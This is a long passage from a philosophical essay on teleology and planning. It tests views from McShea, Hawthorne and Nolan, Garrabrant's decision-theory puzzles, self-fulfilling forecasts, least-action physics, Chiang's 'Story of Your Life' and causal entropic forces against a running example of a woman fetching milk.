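Alston says that his account avoids accidents like the nephew's because a plan in use leaves no gap between cause and action, but this is more than he can show. Suppose a conspirator plans to signal by dropping a glass, and as she carries out the plan she becomes so nervous that the glass slips from her fingers. The plan was in use when the glass fell, but she did not drop it in order to signal. Alston would have to say that the plan was not guiding her fingers at that moment. That is true, but "guiding" then needs the same explanation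 that causalists must give for "in the right way".

### Direction from a surrounding field

Daniel McShea's *Teleology*, a summary of work he has published since 2012, starts with examples simpler than people and reaches a different conclusion about where direction comes from. A homing torpedo can find its target ship from many starting points and returns to its course if knocked off it. A cell in a developing embryo can migrate to its proper place in much the same way. To an onlooker, both might seem to be drawn by where they will end up.

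McShea argues that a field, a large physical structure that surrounds them, directs them. The torpedo moves within the sound spreading out from the ship, and the cell within a chemical gradient. Wherever the torpedo strays, the sound is there too, and steers it back. On this view, the apparent pull of the future comes from the surrounding space and has nothing to do with time. The torpedo responds to something slightly in the past. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so from three kilometres away the torpedo is steering by a noise the ship made two seconds ago.

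McShea uses a helium balloon to explain how something large can direct something small. If someone moves the balloon three centimetres to the left, any one atom inside may be travelling to the right at that moment, but over a longer time its average position also shifts three centimetres to the left. He does not think a helium atom has goals. He adds that a goal-directed thing needs a balance between direction from the field and freedom to wander, because something that never strayed would have no errors to correct.

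The theory works well where the target sends something out, as with the torpedo, the cell and an animal following a scent. But the milk in the shop sent nothing to the woman's kitchen. For people, McShea suggests that wants are themselves fields, large structures in the brain that surround and direct thought. A man sets out to post a letter, stops to pick up the newspaper, takes a phone call, drives around a closed road and still gets to the post office, and McShea thinks the want was directing him throughout. He acknowledges that this is speculation. Even if it is true, a chemical gradient leads to one place, whereas a desire for milk might lead a person to a shop, a neighbour's door or a telephone. The field's size does not explain what makes it a desire for milk in particular.

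The marble in Bedau's bowl also moves within a gravitational field, though it has no goal. Kodaj tries to exclude it with a further test, which is whether it can get around barriers. The marble would get stuck behind barriers on the inside of the bowl, whereas a rat in a maze would go around them. But a torpedo that merely steered towards the noise would also get stuck if a sandbank were in its way. Perhaps goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the torpedo has less of it than McShea's comparison with people suggests.

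McShea's proposal concerns only what produces behaviour. It fits the present-state view, which counts the surroundings among the present causes, but McShea gives them a much larger role than Davidson did.

### Laws that favour outcomes

In *What Would Teleological Causation Be?* (2006), John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan explored the more radical possibility that the laws of nature really do favour certain outcomes, and asked what nature would then be like. Taylor had earlier described a teleological law as one that would single out a result, which would come about unless something interfered. He contrasted this with Newton's law of inertia, which singles out no direction in which bodies naturally move.

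Kodaj describes Hawthorne and Nolan's main example, a stone that seeks the centre of the Earth, as Aristotle thought stones did. Under their law, the stone takes, at each moment, whichever available path will bring it towards the centre fastest for the next short while. If someone drops it down a well where a bucket is hanging, it lands in the bucket and stays there, because moving sideways would bring it no closer just then. Hawthorne and Nolan make the law local in this way because a stone that always took the quickest path to the centre would go around the bucket, and stones don't do that.

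A stone that followed this law would be directed at an outcome without any help from the future, because its path would depend on where the centre is and which ways are open at the time. The stone in the bucket never reaches the centre but still follows the law, so the law can accommodate failed goals, which a cause in the future could not. However, Kodaj points out that the law is false in our world, since a stone released on the International Space Station does not head for the centre of the Earth. He also notes that the law resembles the "least action" principles of physics. In *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, Glick (2023) treats these principles as explaining without causes, but in a different way from ordinary purposes.

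Kodaj's main objection is that the law does not generalise to goals that are not places. A king who wants to conquer Prussia may do better to wait. The woman, too, might have had to go upstairs for her purse, which would have taken her further from the shop. If she had followed a rule of getting closer at every moment, she would have left without any money.

He returns instead to the behavioural definition that Scheffler attacked, and treats a goal as whatever a thing has a robust disposition to reach. For the strong kind of teleology that modern science is supposed to have abolished, he adds that the disposition must not reduce to the properties of the thing's parts or of anything else. In the most extreme case it would not reduce even to the thing's own other properties. It would then be a long, varied list of what the thing would do from different starting points and around different obstacles,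 unified only by the outcome. In that sense the goal would explain the behaviour without causing it, and could do so even if the outcome never came about. Rats are not known to have such a disposition. A rat's ability to find food depends on its nose, legs and brain. Dependence is not the same as reduction, but anyone who thinks part of the ability does not reduce to these has to show what that part is.

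### Two different disagreements

McDonough's *Introduction* (2020) to a history of teleology gives an example similar to the walk to the shop. His daughter goes into the kitchen in order to get a cookie. He asks whether her getting the cookie is a cause of her going and, if it is not, whether he has explained why she went by mentioning it.

A defender of the present-state view would say that the cause is her wanting the cookie, and Wilson, Sehon and Alston can accept everything this implies about her brain and her legs. They disagree with the present-state view about what counts as an explanation, and they have a good point. A neighbour who knew she was out to get milk could have told her about the petrol station, but one who had only a list of the neurons that fired would not have known to mention it.

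Laws like Hawthorne and Nolan's would be different, because they concern what produces behaviour. So does Taylor's formula, if the laws it describes are basic. Taylor thought the choice between mechanistic and teleological explanation was an empirical question that the evidence in 1964 could not settle. If the basic laws of behaviour did favour outcomes, someone who knew the state of every cell in the woman's body and all the laws that govern cells would sometimes predict her movements wrongly. Her actual movements would differ from the predictions in ways that tended to get her the milk.

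## The view that the future acts through agents

Some people hold that the future acts on the present through agents, usually without proposing new laws of nature. Scott Garrabrant wrote that "agency is time travel" in *Saving Time* (2021), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the theory of artificial intelligence. He described an agent as "a mechanism through which the future is able to affect the past". The agent predicts the consequences of each action it could take and chooses by comparing these predictions. In that sense, he wrote, the consequence causes the action, although the action comes first in ordinary physical time.

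Taken literally, this would mean that milk in the kitchen at half past seven made the woman stand up at seven. The case where the shop was closed is a problem for that reading, because she still stood up but there was no milk at half past seven. But Garrabrant qualified his claim with "in that sense", and he knew that an agent works with a model. He still talked of time travel because he had been working on decision puzzles in which the ordinary order of events seems to get in the way.

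### Newcomb's problem and "logical" time

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these puzzles, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman with an excellent record of predicting what people will do puts two boxes in front of a man. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is closed. He may take both boxes or only the closed one. Yesterday she put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted he would take only that one, and left it empty if she predicted he would take both.

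Suppose her predictions are right 99% of the time. People who take only the closed box then average $990,000 (99% of a million), and people who take both average $11,000 (1% of a million, plus the $1,000). That is a strong argument for leaving the $1,000 behind. But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way the man will be $1,000 richer if he takes both. Philosophers still disagree about what he should do.

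Garrabrant thinks the puzzle is confusing because we want to treat the man's decision as coming before the filling of the boxes, though physically it comes after. He suggests that we may need a "logical" time as well as the time of physics. He equates time with causality, so a puzzle about dependence is also a puzzle about order in time.

Arithmetic gives a simpler case of such an order. If one calculator works out 17 × 23 on Monday and another on Tuesday, both show 391. Neither display caused the other, but both depend on what 17 × 23 is, and in that sense the product comes before both. Now suppose the predictor ran an exact simulation of the man's reasoning yesterday. He reasons the same way today and reaches the same result. One could say that this result comes before both the filling of the boxes and his choice. Garrabrant admits that he does not understand where logical time comes from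 or how anyone could learn it.

Someone who tracked every atom in the room would say that the predictor filled the boxes first. Garrabrant agrees that this view is useful, but he thinks the man made up of those atoms shouldn't decide as though he were helpless to change anything. Perhaps there are several kinds of "before", one for physics and another for the agent. Garrabrant accepts this but doesn't think it is enough, because in other cases the order seems to form a loop.

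His main example of a loop is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the players are computer programs that have each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit their rule.

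In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If there is a proof of S, each program will find it, given a long enough search, and then cooperate, which makes S true. The programs can prove this from each other's code, so by Löb's theorem they can prove S itself, and they cooperate.

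Garrabrant wants to say that each FairBot program's cooperation causes the other's, and he considers this loop an important part of the situation. He also mentions feedback, which people like to draw as a loop. The loop between a thermostat's heater and its room disappears if the drawing has a separate heater and room for each moment. The loop between the two FairBots is harder to remove this way, because neither has to choose before the other.

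These cases support the slogan less than they might seem to. In Newcomb's problem, a decision appears to affect an earlier prediction, whereas in the slogan a consequence affects an earlier decision. The puzzle also depends on someone else having modelled the man's reasoning. The shopkeeper locked up, but not because he had worked out that the woman was coming. On an ordinary evening she thinks first and then walks, so there is nothing for a second order of events to explain.

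Even the man with the boxes does not have to believe that he can affect yesterday. The way he reasons already existed then, and it explains both the prediction and his choice. Whether he should therefore leave the $1,000 depends on what makes a decision rational, and people can think he should without accepting backward causation.

### A model that comes before the choice

Later in the essay, Garrabrant proposes a way out of the loops, which retracts most of the slogan. He distinguishes an abstract model of the consequences from the physical consequences. The model comes causally before the choice, which comes before the physical consequences. Likewise, an abstract model of the man's action comes before the boxes are filled, and an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the two programs run.

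For the shopper, this sequence starts with a model of coming home with milk, followed by a decision, a walk, and whatever is in the kitchen at half past seven. The present-state view gives the same sequence. Garrabrant agrees with that view about what produced the walk, though someone who had read only the slogan might think he opposed it.

We can't explain the woman's walks by saying that the consequence was already there in outline. Garrabrant's description of the model may suggest this, because it treats the model as a coarse version of a structure whose more refined version comes at a different time. If her thought of milk was a coarse version of the milk, then perhaps the consequence did come before the choice. This works fairly well for Tuesday, when the shop was open. Her thought left out the size of the carton and the change from her purse, but what it included came true. On Monday,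 however, no milk reached the kitchen, so there was nothing for her thought to be a coarse version of. On both evenings she had a model of the consequences, and a model can be false in a way that a coarse version can't, since a coarse version only leaves out details.

Garrabrant ends with a technical problem that also comes from the idea that one thing is a coarse version of another. The best understanding of time he knows of comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causal relations as arrows from earlier variables to later ones. Suppose one variable is how many millilitres of milk are in the kitchen and another is whether there is any milk at all. The first determines the second, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed variable to the coarse one, but Garrabrant needs the coarse one to come first.

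He considers putting the abstract variable first, but one could then add a copy of it after the detailed variable, and the two copies would always have the same value. Nothing in the diagram would prevent swapping them, so the diagram could not establish which one really comes first. He concludes that Pearl's models are not ready to handle variables that are abstract versions of other variables. He wrote the essay as a preamble to his own framework, finite factored sets.

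This problem may be important for Newcomb's problem and for FairBots, but we don't need to solve it to explain the shopper's case. Her thought of milk and the milk itself can each exist without the other. We can draw one arrow from her thought to her walk, and arrows from the walk and the shop's opening hours to the milk. This diagram has no loop, and none of its variables is an abstract version of another.

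### Whether predictions bring information back

Some people have since used the slogan to support the broader claim that predictions let information have "retrocausal" effects, because an agent with an accurate model can draw on information from possible futures. They accept that literal time travel is impossible. In one of their examples, a man puts a second packet of crisps out of reach because he expects to regret eating it, as he did the last five times.

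Critics reply that he learned this from the last five times, and that nothing reached him from the future. Suppose the manufacturer has changed the recipe without his knowing, so that a second packet would now do him no harm. He still puts it out of reach. Or suppose crisps have always agreed with him but this packet has gone off. He eats it. In both cases the consequence has changed but his behaviour hasn't, whereas different memories of earlier packets would have changed what he did. The critics make the same point with the thermostat and the open window, but the crisps are a better test because the man, unlike the thermostat, makes a prediction.

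The more accurate a prediction is, the more tempting it is to say that the predicted event caused the actions based on it. Suppose that in January 2026 a family booked a room in northern Spain to see the total solar eclipse on 12 August. Astronomers had worked out the date from earlier observations of the Sun and Moon, and the movements they observed also led to the eclipse. The booking matched the eclipse because both depended on those movements. August can seem to have affected January because the family would have booked for a week later if the eclipse had been due then. But if an unknown body had knocked the Moon off course in March, the eclipse would not have happened on that date, and the family would still have made the booking in January. Nothing of that sort happens to the Moon, so eclipses occur when predicted, whereas predictions about shops are often wrong.

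The time-travel language does capture something that any account of planning has to include. A planner chooses actions based on the consequences it predicts, so a change in what would happen can change its choice if it can foresee the change. If the shopkeeper had put up a notice on Sunday about closing early on Mondays, the woman could have read it and gone to the petrol station instead.

But the language is misleading about how the consequence makes this difference. The woman would have changed her route because of a notice that was there on Sunday. If a burst pipe had closed the shop without warning at five to seven, she would have come home without milk just the same, but she would still have set out for the shop.

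Defenders of the retrocausal description also appeal to the agent's own point of view. They concede that, seen from outside, it is the agent's conception of the future that has effects. But they say an agent can only see things from inside, where it has no access to the world apart from its model, so its conception of the future is the only future it can deal with.

The critics answer that people can tell their models from the world quite well, especially when something surprises them, as the locked door surprised the woman. The defenders reply that she learned even this through perception, which also depends on her model, and that all she could do was replace the model with a better one. Some agents can't do even that. A robot vacuum cleaner turned on its back may keep spinning its wheels because, according to its model, spinning them moves it forward.

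The defenders may be right about perception, but this doesn't help them show that information comes back from the future. If an agent has access only to its model, the actual future does not reach it, as the critics said.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The defenders' better argument starts from the fact that an agent's predictions can affect what it does. If a man predicts that a ball thrown at him will hit him in the face, he will put up his hand, and the prediction will be false. He therefore needs a prediction that stays true after he responds to it, such as that he will catch the ball. The defenders call such a future an "attractor".

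The man may not have to reason in a circle. He could ask what would happen if he put up his hand, if he ducked and if he stood still, and then do whichever has the best result. His choice does not make any of these conditional predictions false. After he has ducked, it is still true that the ball would have hit him if he had stood still. Similarly, the woman predicts that she will oversleep on Saturday and sets an alarm. This makes "I will oversleep" false, but not "if I don't set an alarm, I will oversleep".

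The defenders tentatively reply that people don't usually go through a list of options in this way, especially when a ball is in the air. They think people work forward from possible actions and backward from possible outcomes until an action and an outcome fit together. This may well be closer to what people do, but it is a claim about psychology, and on either account everything that determines the man's response happens before he catches the ball.

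A forecaster faces a real circularity when people respond to her published forecast, because the outcome she is predicting then depends on her prediction. Suppose a newspaper editor wants to forecast turnout in a local election. People in the town are more willing to vote if they expect others to, and a published forecast of p produces a turnout of 0.2 + 0.5p.

| Published forecast | Turnout it produces |
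|---|---|
| 20% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% |

For the forecast to come true, p must equal 0.2 + 0.5p. Taking 0.5p from both sides gives 0.5p = 0.2, so p = 0.4. Mathematicians call 0.4 a fixed point of the rule because a forecast of 0.4 produces a turnout of 0.4. It is the only fixed point, because turnout would exceed any lower forecast and fall short of any higher one.

The editor publishes a forecast of 40%, and a week later 40% of the town votes. She calculated the forecast from a rule she already knew, which describes how people in the town respond to forecasts: turnout is 0.2 plus 0.5 times the forecast. The result therefore didn't have to reach her from the future. She could also have found it before the vote by trial and error. If she puts 80% into the rule, she gets 60%. Putting each answer back in gives 50%, then 45%, then 42.5%, each half as far from 40% as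 the one before.

Now suppose it rains heavily on election day and the turnout is only 0.1 + 0.5p. Her forecast of 40% produces a turnout of 30%. A forecast of 20% would have come true, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. She published 40% because she was using the rule for a dry day, and neither the later rain nor the turnout changed her forecast.

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon used fixed points to answer the worry that polls must always turn out wrong if voters react to them. He argued that, under fairly mild assumptions, there is always some forecast that will come true. The main assumption is that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. For example, turnout can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so at some forecast in that range the two must be equal.

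If a small change in the forecast can make the result jump, there may be no forecast that is still correct after people react to it. Suppose everyone in a village goes to the pub if at most half of them are forecast to go, and everyone stays at home if the forecast is higher, so that every forecast is wrong.

With other rules, more than one forecast can come true. Suppose 10% of a club's members will go to its annual dinner whatever happens, but 80% will go if the forecast is at least 50%. A forecast of 10% will come true, and so will a forecast of 80%. If futures caused their own predictions, there would be no more reason to expect one of these forecasts than the other. The outcome actually depends on which number the club secretary prints on the invitation. If she prefers the fuller dinner, that preference and her knowledge of the members lead her to print 80%.

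Self-fulfilling predictions can do harm in the same way. A bank that could easily meet normal withdrawals may fail because its customers hear a rumour that it will fail and all ask for their money. If they queue on Monday and the bank closes on Friday, the closure does not explain the queue, because the rumour would have produced the same queue even if the government had saved the bank on Thursday.

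In *An Introduction to Neo-Fatalism*, Julius Vidal observes that people consider fate an outdated superstition but routinely hear that technological progress, war or collapse is inevitable. Some of these forecasts may be true only because of how people respond to them. If a government thinks war with its neighbour is inevitable, it may build up its army, and the neighbour may do the same in response, until one of them attacks. The first government's belief caused it to arm, not the later war. Anyone who wants to prevent the war can try to change what the two governments believe about each other or how they respond.

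## The view that a plan is like a path fixed at both ends

The variational reading of plans, on which start and goal together determine what a person does, is modelled on variational principles in physics. Physicists usually work out what a system will do next from what it is doing now. With a variational principle, they instead find the actual path by comparing some quantity over whole possible paths between a given start and end.

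### Light entering water

Light bends where it enters water. In 1637 René Descartes published the rule it follows. A ray makes one angle with the vertical in air and another in water, and the ratio of the sines of those angles is the same for every ray. He derived this by comparing light to tennis balls hit through thin cloth. According to McDonough (2009), in *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics*, the mathematician Pierre de Fermat thought the derivation a fallacy and looked for another. Mathematicians already knew that light usually takes the shortest path from one point to another by way of a mirror. Light entering water can't be taking the shortest path, because that would be a straight line, so Fermat proposed that light takes the quickest path.

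Suppose a lamp hangs 3 metres above a pool, and a coin lies 4 metres below the surface and 7 metres away horizontally. Light travels 30 centimetres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second) in air and about three-quarters of that in water.

| Where the path enters the water | Distance in air | Distance in water | Total distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m along (straight line) | 4.24 m | 5.66 m | 9.90 m | 39.3 ns |
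| 4 m along | 5.00 m | 5.00 m | 10.00 m | 38.9 ns |
| 5 m along | 5.83 m | 4.47 m | 10.30 m | 39.3 ns |

The straight line is the shortest path, but it isn't the quickest because too much of it is in the water, where light is slower. The path that enters at 5 metres has less water to cross, but the extra time in the air is greater than the time saved in the water. The quickest path enters at 4 metres. There the sines of the two angles are 4/5 and 3/5, and their ratio, 4 to 3, is also the ratio of the two speeds. Fermat proved the general result and was astonished to find that it was Descartes's law, which he had set out to refute.

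Descartes's followers had two objections. They believed that light travels faster in water than in air, so its path would not be the quickest. Mid-nineteenth-century experiments proved them wrong. They also pointed out, correctly, that light reflected by a concave mirror sometimes takes the longest path available.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered the second objection by changing the principle. He multiplied the length of each path by the resistance of the material and called the result the path's "ease". He said that light takes the path whose ease is unique, whether it is the smallest or the largest. He explained "unique" in terms of twins. On a curve that dips and rises again, most points have a twin at the same height on the other side, but the lowest point has none. In the pool, the paths that enter at 3 and 5 metres are very nearly twins, while the path that enters at 4 metres has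 no twin.

### A thrown ball

In mechanics, the quantity to compare is the action integral. At every moment, take the energy a body has because it is moving (kinetic energy) and subtract the energy it has because of its position, such as its height (potential energy). Then add up the difference over the whole time:

S = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) dt

According to the principle of least action, the actual path between two places, in a given time, is one for which the action S is stationary. A very small change to the path makes almost no difference to S, just as a short step from the bottom of a valley makes almost no difference to one's altitude. Let y(t) be the actual path and h(t) any change to it that is zero at both ends. If εh(t) is added to the path, then dS/dε = 0 when ε = 0, which physicists write as δS = 0. "Least" is a little misleading, because a stationary value is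 usually a minimum but need not be.

Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up from height 0 and it is back at height 0 two seconds later. Gravity is 10 m/s². Consider the paths

y = a·t(2 − t)

All of them start and end at height 0 at the right times, and a is the height in metres that the ball reaches halfway through. Its velocity is 2a(1 − t), so its kinetic energy is 2a²(1 − t)², which adds up to 4a²/3 over the two seconds. Its potential energy is 10a·t(2 − t), which adds up to 40a/3. So

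S = 4a²/3 − 40a/3

| Greatest height, a | Launch speed | Action integral, S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 8 m/s | −32.00 |
| 4.9 m | 9.8 m/s | −33.32 |
| 5 m | 10 m/s | −33.33 |
| 5.1 m | 10.2 m/s | −33.32 |
| 6 m | 12 m/s | −32.00 |

A higher path lowers S because potential energy is subtracted, but the ball has to move faster to get up there and back in time, which raises S. S is lowest at a height of 5 metres. An error of one metre in the height raises S by 1.33. An error of a tenth of a metre raises it by only a hundredth as much, which is what it means here for S to be stationary. The paths at 4 and 6 metres have the same S, and Leibniz would have called them twins.

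Newton's laws give the same answer. A ball that leaves the hand at 10 m/s loses 10 m/s every second, so it stops after one second, 5 metres up, and is back after two. The table covers only one family of paths, but no other path with the same two ends has a lower S. For example, a ball that rose to 5 metres and came back down at one constant speed would have an S of −25.

*Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (Terekhovich, 2015) contrasts two ways of calculating a body's motion. In Newton's method, we start with the body's current position and velocity and calculate where it will be at the next instant. In William Rowan Hamilton's nineteenth-century form of the principle of least action, we start with the body's first and last positions, and their times, and calculate the path between them.

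Physics looks purposive when we ask Hamilton's question. If the ball has to be back after three seconds instead of two, the path with the lowest S leaves the hand at 15 m/s and reaches 11.25 metres. Only the required end has changed, but the path is different from the first instant. Terekhovich writes that it is as if the final state determined how the system gets there. Likewise, if the coin were a metre further off, the ray that reaches it would have left the lamp at another angle.

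The principle of least action compares complete paths, whereas the stone Hawthorne and Nolan imagined took only the best short step at each moment.

### The case for final causes in physics

Leibniz accepted the broad aims of the new mechanical science, but he thought final causes could help people make discoveries in physics. His best evidence was the law for how light bends when it enters water. He called Descartes's explanation by efficient causes "extremely forced". The Dutch mathematician Willebrord Snell had found the law before Descartes published it, and Leibniz had no doubt that Snell had done so by asking about final causes. Snell's route to the law is uncertain, so this is weaker evidence than Fermat's derivation, which did start from the quickest path. McDonough describes Leibniz's teleology as "thin" because it drops the scholastic doctrines that had made final causes look absurd.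 A person can derive the ray's path by asking which route to a given end point stands out from the others, without supposing that the ray has desires.

Leibniz also had a deeper theory, which may explain why he found such laws natural. He held that every possible thing tends towards existence. In his view, many possible things cannot exist together, so they compete, and the most perfect combination comes to exist. Terekhovich extends this to mechanics, proposing that all of a ball's possible paths tend to exist and the one with the least action becomes actual. This gives the paths not taken a role in the explanation, but nobody could observe the competition between them.

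In the 1740s the French mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis announced his own principle of least action. He defined "quantity of action" as mass times speed times distance, and claimed that any change in nature uses as little of it as possible. Meer explains in *Between Old and New Teleology* that Maupertuis regarded this as a new kind of teleology. The old kind inferred a wise creator from particular marvels, such as the build of an animal or the immensity of the heavens. Maupertuis believed in the creator but thought there were already too many proofs of this sort. He argued that the bodies of animals and plants are so intricate, and people know so little about what the parts are for, that nobody can judge how wisely they were made. He thought people should look for purpose in the most general laws, which hold for every collision.

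This partly answers Bacon's complaint that people read their own purposes into nature, because anyone can calculate Maupertuis's quantity and check whether it is as small as possible. But a small quantity is evidence of purpose only if somebody would have wanted it small, and calling it thrift compares nature to a careful housekeeper. That comparison fails where the quantity is at a maximum, which is one reason Hamilton rejected it.

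Max Planck, the German physicist who began quantum theory in 1900, thought that of all the general laws discovered in recent centuries, the principle of least action perhaps came closest to the ideal goal of theoretical physics. Terekhovich reports that Planck saw final causes in the principle as an alternative form of ordinary causality, with equal standing. This claim does not rest on thrift, and it is more modest than Maupertuis's and harder to attack. A physicist can explain the ball's flight from its start or from both its ends and get the same flight. Planck held that this equivalence gives neither explanation priority, though most physicists treat the principle as just a convenient method of calculation.

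### Minds that think in whole paths

Ted Chiang's short story "Story of Your Life" (1998) imagines aliens, the heptapods, for whom the second description comes naturally. When they arrive on Earth, the linguist Louise Banks learns their language while the physicist Gary Donnelly tries to discuss physics with them. The physicists make no progress with simple algebra. The breakthrough comes with Fermat's principle, which humans need advanced mathematics to describe. The heptapods find the action integral elementary but need very strange mathematics to define velocity.

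Donnelly draws light entering water and tells Banks that, loosely speaking, the ray would have to work out how long every path takes before it set off. Banks concludes that it would have to know where it would end up. This reminds her of the heptapods' writing. The first stroke of one long sentence runs through several of its clauses, so the writer must have had the whole sentence in mind before drawing that stroke.

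Banks comes to think that people and heptapods interpret the same physical world in two ways, "one causal and the other teleological, both valid". People experience events one after another and see causes, while heptapods experience them all at once and see a purpose, which is to minimise or maximise some quantity. Heptapods still hold conversations although they know what everyone will say, much as wedding guests know the words of the ceremony but somebody must still speak them for it to take effect. As Banks learns to think in the heptapods' written language, she begins to "remember" her own future, including the death of the daughter she has not yet had.

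The essayist Gwern argues in *'Story Of Your Life' Is Not A Time-Travel Story* that neither Banks nor the heptapods can see the future, though many readers conclude that Banks can. Nothing Banks does requires knowledge of later events. When her daughter wants a term for a situation in which both sides can win, Banks remembers "non-zero-sum game", which she had heard Donnelly use at a briefing years earlier. She never learns why the heptapods leave. Her daughter dies in a climbing accident at twenty-five, which Banks could have tried to prevent with a simple reminder. The story also spends pages on refraction, which a story about time travel would have little reason to do.

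Gwern's alternative is that the heptapods have a different psychology. A mind can work backwards from the present, which people call remembering, or forwards, which they call predicting and planning. Both are often wrong, and more often the further they go from the present. People feel that the past is settled and the future open. Gwern suggests that a heptapod could feel the opposite while doing the same calculations. It always has in mind the whole course from the present moment to its goal. When something goes wrong, it has to plan again, but it need not feel surprised. Instead, it revises its understanding of what came before.

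A heptapod that went to the shop on Monday would therefore set out sure that the evening would end with milk. At the locked door, it would immediately be just as sure of a different evening. Gwern calls this perspective on the events as valid as the ordinary causal one because both make the same predictions "once the start and end points are fixed". Gwern quotes Euler, who wrote in 1744 that mathematicians could study nature with equal success through efficient or final causes.

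The story supports Gwern's reading less than Gwern suggests. Banks says outright that she knows the future, and Chiang has said that the story belongs, in a sense, with his others about a single fixed timeline. Gwern's version is still the better account of minds, because it can include mistakes. However, Gwern's heptapod is guided by an end point it has worked out from present evidence, so this version gives the same explanation of what produces the behaviour as the present-state view. Orzel, in *Variational Principles and the Story of Your Life*, also raises an objection from physics, that Fermat's principle gives the path to a point if the light gets there but does not establish that it will.

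### Forces from possible futures

The heptapods have a destination in mind. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, tried to get behaviour that looks intelligent out of whole future paths without any particular destination. They start from entropy, which measures how many possibilities there are and how evenly probability is spread over them. Their entropy is that of the paths a system might follow from its present state over a length of time τ:

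H = −k ∫ P(path | present state) ln P(path | present state) d(path)

P is the probability of a path, and k is a constant that sets the units. If there were only four possible paths, all equally likely, H would be k times ln 4, or about 1.39k. With eight it would be 2.08k. Wissner-Gross and Freer then suppose that a force acts on the system:

F = T∇H

The gradient ∇H describes how steeply H rises as the present state changes, and T, a kind of temperature, sets the strength of the force. The force pushes the system towards states that leave it a greater variety of possible futures.

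They simulated four systems. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the middle, where it was furthest from the walls. In the second, the force acted on a cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced there, since an upright pole can easily fall to any other angle.

The other two simulations copied tests that psychologists give to animals. In one, a large disc could not fit into a tube that had a small disc stuck inside. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first, and it could then push that one around as well. In the other, two discs in separate compartments had to push down on the two ends of a string at the same time to bring an object within reach. The force acted on each disc independently, but they lined up and pushed down at the same time.

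Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that this might be the basis of a general physical theory of adaptive behaviour. They found that the behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough and covered enough of the future. For the pole, τ had to be longer than the time the pole would take to swing through half a circle. The force disappears if τ shrinks to zero. It also disappears if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because only one path is then possible.

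"The future" here means possible futures, and most of the paths in the calculation never happen. Wissner-Gross and Freer propose that an animal could estimate the force by sampling futures from a model it has learned, which would make it another planner that relies on present predictions. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) goes further and treats the principle as a claim about an observer's knowledge. Suppose a mouse can go through a left door that leads to one room or a right door that leads to nine. An observer who thinks all ten rooms are equally likely should expect it to go right nine times out of ten, without assuming that any force acts on the mouse.

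The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. The science writer Ball (2013) reports in *Stuck in the middle again* that one of their complaints was that the physics is made up. Real particles show no sign of looking ahead to keep their options open. Ball replies that physicists often ask what would happen if some invented law were true, and learn from the answer. Davis told him that physicists may like a short equation that produces something resembling intelligence, but that he and Marcus cared little about brevity and wanted a theory that explains or computes more than existing ones do.

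Ball came to think that his opponents' main target was a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica. The video claims that the software can reproduce complex human behaviour and make money by trading stocks without being told to. Ball thought these claims went much too far. He and his opponents were partly talking about different things, because the simulations can be interesting physics and still be poor evidence about animals. A disc that frees another disc has done what a crow does in the test, but this doesn't show that the crow does it for the same reason.

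Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, made the more damaging criticism that the formula may not produce the force at all. Suppose a particle gets a random push to the left or right once a second. After three seconds there are eight equally likely sequences of pushes, wherever the particle started. H is therefore the same everywhere, so it has no slope and there is no force. Kappen proves this for any system with discrete time steps and noise that does not depend on the system's state, and he says all four simulations are of this kind. Absorbing walls would make a difference, but these walls reflect the particle, and a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that carries on. He allows that variables hidden from the calculation might explain the tool and the cooperation, but not the box or the pole. If he is right, the box and pole results came from something in the simulations that the published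 formula leaves out.

Even a corrected formula would have limited use in explaining what people do. A preference for keeping futures open might explain why the woman takes her purse, because she can do more with money than without it. It would not explain why she comes home once she has milk, or why she wanted milk and not bread. The calculation fixes only the start of the path, whereas a plan also has a goal.

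### Start and goal together

The analogy is strongest when it stays close to the example of the ball. Finding the ball's path requires two facts, such as its starting height and either its launch speed or its height two seconds later. For a ball that starts at height 0, a launch speed of 10 m/s implies a return after two seconds, and vice versa. Either height alone is compatible with any launch speed.

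Given only her situation, the woman in her kitchen at seven o'clock might take a bath or go to bed early. Her goal alone doesn't settle a route either, because someone with the same goal who lived beside the petrol station would go there, and a farmer might go out to the cow. Her situation and goal, together with her beliefs about the streets and opening hours, narrow the options to nearly one course of action. They select that course as a whole, including any steps that lead away from the shop. She goes upstairs for her purse because the course that includes this detour is the one that ends with her having milk. Kodaj objected that the stone's law could not allow for such detours, but a comparison of whole paths can allow for them.

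The variational reading has to account for Monday, when the shop was closed and the milk never reached the kitchen. The ball, by contrast, really is at the end point of its path after two seconds. A defender can reply that the calculation uses the outcome the walk was directed at, whether or not it comes about. Similarly, one can calculate the throw that would bring a ball back after two seconds even if somebody catches it after one, and the launch speed is still 10 m/s. At the locked door she has a new starting point but the same goal, so the same reasoning gives a new course, which would lead to the petrol station if she knew about it.

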